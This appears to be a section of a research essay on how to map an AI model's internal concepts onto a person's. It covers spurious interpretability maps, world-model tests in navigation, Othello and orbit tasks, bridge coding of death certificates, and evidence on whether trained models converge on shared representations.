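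As a simplified example, suppose a network adds two-digit numbers. One of its activations, d, is 1 when the sum needs a carry and −1 when it doesn't, but no later step uses d. Another activation, s, is normally 0. Pushing s above 1 raises the answer by 10, and pushing it below −1 lowers the answer by 10. Now we keep d but replace s with w = s − d. This change of variables is linear and loses no information, since s = w + d.

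For 27 + 64 = 91, d is 1 and s is 0, so w is −1. To test for a carry variable, we set d to −1, its value for a sum without a carry, and keep w the same. Converting back gives s = −1 − 1 = −2, so the network outputs 81. An algorithm with a carry variable would give the same answer with its carry switched off. The reverse replacement sets s to 2 and adds 10, which also matches the algorithm. The map passes every test, even though the network never uses d to add.

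Something like this seems to happen in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that solves over 99% of such sums. Rotations alone found no carry variable in it, but a slightly more flexible linear map found one that worked well on sums outside the training set. Removing the two dimensions that the map used lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. Models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't normally use those two dimensions to add.

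*Parasite Features* also proves that rotations can fail in this way under stricter conditions, and it gives a way to detect the problem. The test is to move the activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and record how the output changes. In the spurious cases, the direction that separates the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changes the output. The two directions were not perpendicular for a real feature, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

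This continues an older dispute. Makelov and colleagues warned that a map can get its results by combining a part of the network that has no effect on the output with another that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that using inactive parts doesn't by itself make a map wrong. *Parasite Features* instead objects to any map that joins two causally unrelated directions, whether or not either is inactive. This criterion seems better, but it requires an independent way to judge whether two directions are causally unrelated.

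### New inputs and new interventions

Another remedy is to test a map on inputs unlike those used to fit it. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for fitting and testing, their flexible maps no longer worked on an untrained model but still worked perfectly on the trained one. The test thus exposed maps that had relied on particular names, but it doesn't expose the spurious carry, which also works for new sums.

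New inputs also have to include cases where the candidate maps disagree. If all the dry food we test is good, a map to "good" and a map to "dry" will agree on it, however much we test. A loaf of mouldy bread would distinguish the two maps, because it is dry but not good.

New kinds of intervention can expose faults in a map that new inputs don't. Removing the two dimensions from Llama was a new kind of intervention, because the researchers had fitted the map by replacing values, not by removing them. We can also require interventions to be simple. Suppose a model has two variables that we can set separately, x₁ for whether food is spoiled and x₂ for whether it is moist, each 0 or 1. We could recode them as y₁, which is 1 when exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1, and y₂ = x₂. This loses no information, but making the food unspoiled now means copying y₂ into y₁ instead of setting y₁ to a fixed value.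 Requiring every intervention to set its variables to fixed values would exclude this recoding.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) uses the same recoding as an example and proves a general result about representations made of blocks of numbers, where each block stands for one concept. If we recode each block separately, or move the numbers to new positions and keep track of them, every causal abstraction built on those blocks still holds. Any other recoding breaks at least one such abstraction, though others may still hold. Some of the ambiguity is therefore harmless, because we don't need to know how a block encodes moisture as long as we know which block does. But the result assumes we already know the blocks, and finding them is the hard part.

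*Position* (2026) argues that researchers who make causal claims about networks should state the assumptions behind them. For a translation between an AI and a person, this would mean stating which maps were allowed and which kinds of test could have ruled out the chosen one. A map that passes tests using a new kind of intervention on varied inputs deserves much more trust than one with a perfect score on the tests used to fit it.

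### The person's map

The human map f may be harder to find than the AI's. Nobody has written it down, and a person can't list the low-level states that count as spoiled food. We can inspect an AI's network and change its activations, but with people we mostly rely on their judgements. Neuroscientists do fit linear maps from brain recordings to the features of a model, but they too disagree about whether these maps are too permissive or too restrictive.

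Suppose someone calls the mouldy soup, the rotten fruit and the mouldy bread spoiled, and calls the fresh food good. They might use "spoiled" to mean mouldy or rotten, or to mean likely to make someone ill. A map based on either meaning could fit all these judgements, but the two maps classify blue cheese differently, as well as chicken that looks fresh but carries salmonella.

Human mistakes also make it harder to determine the right map. If someone calls a loaf good without noticing the mould underneath, their judgement fits a map on which "spoiled" means "visibly mouldy", but it is an error under the map we want.

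Geiger and colleagues discuss the same problem for a network that follows a simple algorithm except on one input. Some more complicated algorithm matches the network exactly, so we can call the odd answer an error only if we prefer the simpler algorithm despite its worse fit. They suggest that this preference is easier to justify if the larger system tends to correct the answer. People often correct themselves. If we turn the loaf over, the person will probably take back the word "good". We can therefore give people more information and fit f to the judgements they stand by.

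This won't always give a single answer. Someone who has never thought about blue cheese may answer differently depending on how we describe it, and there may be no fact about which human state the cheese falls under. We could then keep several candidates for f and let the AI act only where they agree. It could throw out the mouldy soup, which is spoiled on both maps, and ask about the blue cheese. Asking about the cheese would also help narrow down the candidates, because they disagree about it.

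## What can serve as the shared system in practice

In the kitchen example, L was a short list of foods with two labels each. In practice, we can judge a candidate for L by whether anyone can obtain its states and evaluate both abstraction maps on them, and whether those states include the situations the person cares about.

| Candidate | Obtaining its states | Evaluating both maps | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
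| fundamental physics | impossible for anything as large as a loaf | no known rule for "spoiled" | everything physical |
| simulators and games | easy, since the program stores them | the person's map is often simple, but the AI's needs experiments | whatever the programmers included |
| sensor and text records | easy | possible only if the record determines both labels | whatever someone recorded |
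| the AI's own most detailed model | possible if we can read the network | possible only if the AI's model refines the person's | whatever the AI distinguishes |

Physics has the best coverage and may explain why the grocer's and the chemist's labels agree, but neither of them can use it to label a loaf. A gram of bread contains more than 10²² water molecules, and nobody can record where they all are. Even with such a record, we would need a rule for turning it into "spoiled" or "good".

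### Worlds with known states

A game or simulator stores its complete state, so we can read L directly. The person's categories, such as which player has more discs in Othello, are often easy to compute too. That leaves the AI's map, which researchers can study by testing which states the AI treats alike.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues did this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), using a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They turned trips into lists of directions, such as "east, north", and trained transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to predict the next direction. They trained some models on shortest routes, some on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and some on random walks. The true state at any moment is the current intersection plus the destination.

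Almost every turn the models proposed was legal, but legality is a weak test. The paper illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which players keep dropping discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no information about the board.

The researchers therefore looked at longer continuations. They checked whether the model allowed the same continuations after two different routes to the same state. They also took pairs of different states, found the shortest continuations legal from one state but not the other, and measured how many the model classified correctly. Finally, they forced detours by replacing 10% of the model's turns with random legal ones.

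| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Treats the same state alike | Separates different states | Valid routes despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

We can treat the street map and each model as partitioning the same set of routes. The street map groups routes that lead to the same state. The models trained on shortest routes often split these groups and often merged different ones, so their partitions cut across the street map's. The random-walk model also split groups but almost never merged them, so its partition came close to refining the street map's. However, the test used random pairs of states and may have missed confusions between very similar ones. A map that the researchers reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes still contained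 streets running in impossible directions.

In all three cases, a linear readout of the network's activations gave the correct intersection more than 90% of the time. A network can therefore contain information about its location that it doesn't use consistently when making predictions.

Results for Othello are also mixed. In the same 2024 study, a model trained on championship games failed the tests of longer continuations, while one trained on synthetic games did well. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven language models trained on the game recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. *CivWorldBench* (2026) compared language models' answers with a game engine's record of hidden states in multiplayer worlds. The models were good at extrapolating trends but weak at predicting the effects of interventions.

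### Two accurate models of one orbit

Vafa and colleagues (2025) used planetary orbits, another world with known states. Their network predicted positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999), but after fine-tuning, the forces it predicted fitted a different wrong law of gravity in each of five samples of solar systems.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of this failure to the format of the data. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols and had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network received. They then tested how well a linear readout could recover two kinds of quantity from the network's activations.

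| Past positions visible | Fit for the force on the planet (R²) | Fit for the shape of the orbit (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network represented forces, as Newton did, when it had a short memory, and ellipses, as Kepler did, when it had a long one. Its long-range predictions were more accurate with the long memory.

Neither force nor orbital shape determines the other. The force changes as a planet moves around a single ellipse, and many ellipses pass through any point, where the force is the same for all of them. But a planet's position and velocity together determine both, so they can serve as L for a person who reasons about forces and a network that tracks ellipses. Textbook formulas supply both maps, though few real cases are this convenient. The result also shows that we can't infer an AI's categories from the accuracy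 of its predictions, since a small change in training produced different categories.

The main weakness of simulators is that they leave things out. A kitchen simulator might include mould but not salmonella, and would then class contaminated chicken as good. Its programmers would also have to write a rule for "spoiled", so the simulator could apply the human map only after someone had worked out that map.

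### Classifying the same items

Photographs, sensor logs and written notes are easier to collect than simulators are to build, but they often leave out what a label depends on. A photograph of chicken doesn't show salmonella. If L consists of photographs, the same low-level state can come from both good and spoiled chicken, so the human map is undefined.

We can avoid this by using the items themselves as L without trying to describe them. The person and the AI classify the same items separately, using whatever senses and tests they have. Suppose they classify n items, of which n(h, a) get the human state h and the AI state a. Writing n(a) for the number of items in AI state a, we can estimate the coupling and the translation rule by

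C(h, a) ≈ n(h, a) / n and P(h | a) ≈ n(h, a) / n(a).

Nobody has to write down either abstraction map. Each party only has to apply its own.

The number of items affects how precisely we can estimate the proportion that are good. Suppose 33 of 100 moist items turn out to be good. The standard error is √(0.33 × 0.67 / 100), or about 0.047, so the true proportion plausibly lies between 0.24 and 0.42. With the utilities used earlier, the AI should prefer moist food to frozen food when this proportion is above 0.4, so 100 items are too few to show which food it should prefer. If 132 of 400 moist items are good, the range narrows to between 0.28 and 0.38, so the AI should prefer frozen food.

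Shani and colleagues' comparison of people with language models had this form, but their score only summarises how well the groupings agree, and a translation needs the individual entries. A table with 34 rows and 34 columns has 1,156 entries, more than the 1,049 items in the study.

These counts record each party's judgements, so adding more items won't correct a mistake the person makes every time, such as missing the mould under a loaf.

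### Deaths coded twice

Statisticians use this method when the rules for recording causes of death change. According to the Michigan Department of Community Health, the United States coded causes of death from 1979 to 1998 using the ninth revision of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9), then switched to ICD-10. A disease could therefore seem to become more or less common in 1999 just because its definition had changed.

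Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001) measured this effect in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, using a large sample of 1996 death certificates coded under both revisions, a method called bridge coding. According to *Cause-specific mortality time series analysis*, countries also use bridge coding when they switch from human coders to an automatic system. This second use closely resembles a comparison between a person and an AI.

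The usual result is a comparability ratio, the number of deaths assigned to a cause under the new rules divided by the number under the old ones. *Pediatric complex chronic conditions classification system version 2* gives ratios for several groups of chronic childhood conditions, calculated from US deaths in 1996.

| Group of conditions | Deaths under ICD-9 | Deaths under ICD-10 | Comparability ratio |
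|---|---|---|---|
| neurologic and neuromuscular | 2,466 | 2,337 | 0.948 |
| malignancy | 2,443 | 2,549 | 1.044 |
| premature and neonatal | 949 | 995 | 1.048 |
| metabolic | 274 | 273 | 0.996 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Anderson and colleagues found substantial breaks for some leading causes of death, including Alzheimer's disease and the category of influenza and pneumonia. The CDC, the US public health agency, compares death rates across the change by multiplying the 1998 rate for a cause by that cause's ratio.

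This works for totals but not for translating individual deaths. The two revisions assigned almost the same number of deaths to metabolic conditions, but the ratio would be the same whether they had picked the same deaths or quite different ones. We need the joint counts for a translation.

Harteloh (2025), in *COVID-19 as cause of death*, reports joint counts for a different pair of rules. The study covered all 51,288 Dutch death certificates from 2020 to 2022 that mentioned COVID-19, excluding deaths from external causes such as accidents. With few exceptions, a special WHO instruction attributed a death to COVID-19 if the certificate listed the disease in the chain of events leading to death. The regular ICD-10 rules are instead meant to identify the disease that started the chain, and in this study they gave priority to certain other conditions, such as dementia.

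| | Regular rules: COVID-19 | Regular rules: another cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **WHO instruction: COVID-19** | 25,062 | 22,980 | 48,042 |
| **WHO instruction: another cause** | 111 | 3,135 | 3,246 |
| **Total** | 25,173 | 26,115 | 51,288 |

The comparability ratio is 48,042 / 25,173, or 1.91, and the two rules agreed on 55% of the certificates. The joint counts also show that translation works much better from the regular rules to the WHO instruction than in reverse. Of the 25,173 deaths that the regular rules attribute to COVID-19, the WHO instruction attributes all but 111 to it too. The totals alone would have allowed up to 3,246 exceptions. When the WHO instruction attributes a death to COVID-19, the regular rules do so only 52% of the time.

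Here the certificates serve as L. They contain a tiny fraction of the physical facts about a death, but both rules use only what is written on them, so both maps are well defined. The certificates don't contain enough information to answer some other questions. For example, Harteloh notes that a certificate that mentions COVID-19 doesn't show whether the patient was seriously ill with it or merely tested positive.

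### What a sample misses

An empty cell in a table of counts doesn't prove that a pair of states is impossible. If one item in 1,000 is mouldy bread, a random sample of 300 items has a 74% chance of containing none. Finding none in 300 is only good evidence that mouldy bread makes up less than about 1% of the food. This may be enough to estimate the average quality of dry food, but not to guarantee that it is safe.

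New kinds of item are a harder problem. Death certificates from 1996 couldn't show how to classify deaths from COVID-19, which didn't exist yet and later needed new codes. A larger sample from 1996 wouldn't have helped. An AI that develops new materials or medicines may create states that neither it nor people have classified, and it would have to ask people about them as they arise.

Difficult items may also be missing because someone excluded them. *A Novel Time Series Approach to Bridge Coding Changes* points out that Italy and Canada excluded some records from double coding, probably those hardest to code. Disagreements are likely to be common among these records. The translation also depends on the mix of cases, so CDC warns against applying national ratios to particular age groups, races or sexes.

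We could look for rare cases on purpose, for instance by leaving some bread to go mouldy. This is a good way to find missing pairs. But the proportions in the sample would no longer match those in the kitchen, so we would need to estimate separately how common each kind of item is.

### Using the AI's own model

If an AI tracks more detail than the person, its own model could serve as L. Each AI state would be its own low-level state, and the human map would be Christiano's function c, which exists only if the AI's model refines the person's.

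The Othello models may fail this condition, because they tended to merge boards with the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned several of the models to tell which player had more discs. Models whose predictions followed the true board more closely in other tests learned this category better. An AI's existing categories can therefore affect how easily it learns a person's categories.

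If the AI's model lacks only one or two distinctions, we could add them, for instance by giving the kitchen AI a sensor for spoilage. Finding out which distinctions a large model lacks is harder. We would have less to worry about if all capable models represented the world in much the same way and included the distinctions that people make.

### Whether trained models converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which states that as neural networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from images, text or other data. Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they used a vision model to find the ten most similar images and a language model to find the ten captions most similar to the image's own. They then measured the overlap between the two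 lists, which was greater for better language models.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with more images. The overlap was 13.5% with the original 1,024 images but fell to 0.8% with 15 million. Two models may pick the same neighbour in a small collection because nothing closer is available. With more images to choose from, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with one of another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still overlapped by 35% to 62%, so the larger collection alone doesn't explain the decline.

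Grouping cars by pose cuts across grouping them by make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, which suggests that missing information was not the whole problem.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that larger networks can score higher on these measurements by chance, because their representations have more dimensions and researchers choose the best match among more layers. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs of images and captions to measure the score that unrelated data would produce. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that comparing ten neighbours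 out of about 1,000 items is still a coarse test.

It is also unclear whether more capable models keep converging. Koepke and colleagues found that newer language models no longer followed the original trend on reasoning benchmarks. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that this depends on how much the captions convey about the images and which ability the benchmark measures.

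Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, give conditions under which convergence must happen. They study encoders, networks that turn each observation into a list of numbers, and train them to give similar lists to paired observations, such as two captions of one scene. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- Each observation determines the state of the world it came from.
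- The pairs used to train each encoder relate the same states of the world.
- The training problem has only one best solution, apart from rotations of the lists of numbers.

Under these conditions, encoders trained separately on images and text learn the same representation, up to a rotation. The proof is that if each observation determines its state, then images and text are two sets of names for the same states. Both encoders therefore solve the same problem and reach the same solution.

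The rotation that relates the two encoders is still unknown. Balestriero and LeCun prove that averages and correlations computed separately for each encoder can't determine it. But if the representations have k dimensions, k shared examples are enough, provided they vary in all k directions. The coupling problem is similar, since each party's own statistics may not determine the translation, but shared examples can.

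In their experiments, a text encoder with 109 million parameters, trained on the texts of 940 million web images, reached an overlap of 18.4% on the original test. The best language model they tested had 72 billion parameters and reached 15.4%, so the choice of training pairs can matter more than model size.

A caption describes only part of a scene, so real data violate the first assumption. The person and the kitchen AI would also violate the second, because they group food for different purposes. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't apply to them, although the theorem suggests that training an AI on pairs that people consider alike might help.

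*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that models could share a statistical summary of their data, but that this wouldn't show there is a single underlying reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says there is overwhelming evidence that representations converge, even between models and the human brain, but that researchers disagree about what they converge to. Translation depends less on whether there is a single underlying reality than on whether the shared part includes the categories people care about, and broad agreement about cars and animals doesn't show that it does.

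### Shared features in language models

Even if models don't converge on their own, we may be able to build a common vocabulary for them. A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers normally train a separate one for each network and then have to label its features again. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trains one dictionary for four language models of about a billion parameters each. Each model has its own encoder into the dictionary and decoder out of it.

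The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did. Its features' activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of features matched after separate training. Ognev and colleagues could also attach new models without changing the dictionary or its labels. This could save a lot of work, since a label found for one model may also help explain another.

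However, correlated features needn't have the same effects. Two models could both have a feature that is active in sentences about mould, but it might affect the output of only one of them. Replacing a model's activations with their reconstruction from the dictionary preserved most of its predictive ability, but this tests all the features together. To show that a feature plays the same causal role in two models, we would have to change it in each and compare the results. The dictionary also relates language models only to one another, so the connection to a person still depends on the labels.

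### Linking models through a coarser one

All of the candidates so far are at least as detailed as the models they relate, or are meant to be. *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge* (D'Acunto and Battiloro, 2025) instead relates agents' models through a coarser one. It treats every causal model as one agent's imperfect view and regards the search for a unique true causal description as badly posed. Two agents can communicate if the coarser model is a causal abstraction of both their models. The arrows run from the human and AI models to the shared one, the reverse of a span.

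In the six-item kitchen, the most detailed model that both parties can summarise their states into has just two states, "frozen" and "unfrozen". To pass on a belief, the person translates it into these terms, and the AI then fits the result into its own model. Suppose the person knows an item is spoiled. The AI learns only that it is unfrozen. If the AI fills in the rest from its own frequencies, it concludes that the item is dry with probability 1/4 and moist with probability 3/4. With L, it could have worked out that the item must be moist.

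D'Acunto and Battiloro acknowledge this kind of loss. Whatever is particular to one agent's model doesn't reach the shared one, and the receiving agent may not be able to reconstruct it. What the receiving agent gets can also depend on the route. In one of their examples, agents A and B share one coarse variable, and B and C share another. A's knowledge must pass through both variables and B's model to reach C, so it might arrive in a different form if it went through another agent instead of B.

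One advantage of the coarser model is that it makes fewer distinctions, so it has fewer ways to be wrong. When bread goes mouldy, for example, the label "frozen" or "unfrozen" still applies. These two labels may be enough for an AI that only manages the freezer, but they don't help a person who wants the spoiled food thrown out.

D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa (2025), in *Networks of Causal Abstractions*, develop a way to learn links between several agents' models. The method doesn't need causal graphs, data from interventions, or agents that observe the same items at the same time. They tested it on a simulated trading system with five agents, built from real returns on industry portfolios at two levels of detail, and recovered the links with high precision.

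Each link connects a detailed model to a coarser summary of it, so two cross-cutting models can't be linked directly, though they might be connected through a third. The method also requires the summaries to be linear and to sort the detailed variables into separate groups, and it uses prior knowledge about those groups.

Without joint data, we need assumptions like these, because the person's and the AI's separate frequencies don't always determine how their states correspond. If frozen and unfrozen food were equally common, the frequencies would match whichever way we paired the states. Having both parties classify the same bag of frozen peas could show which pairing is right.
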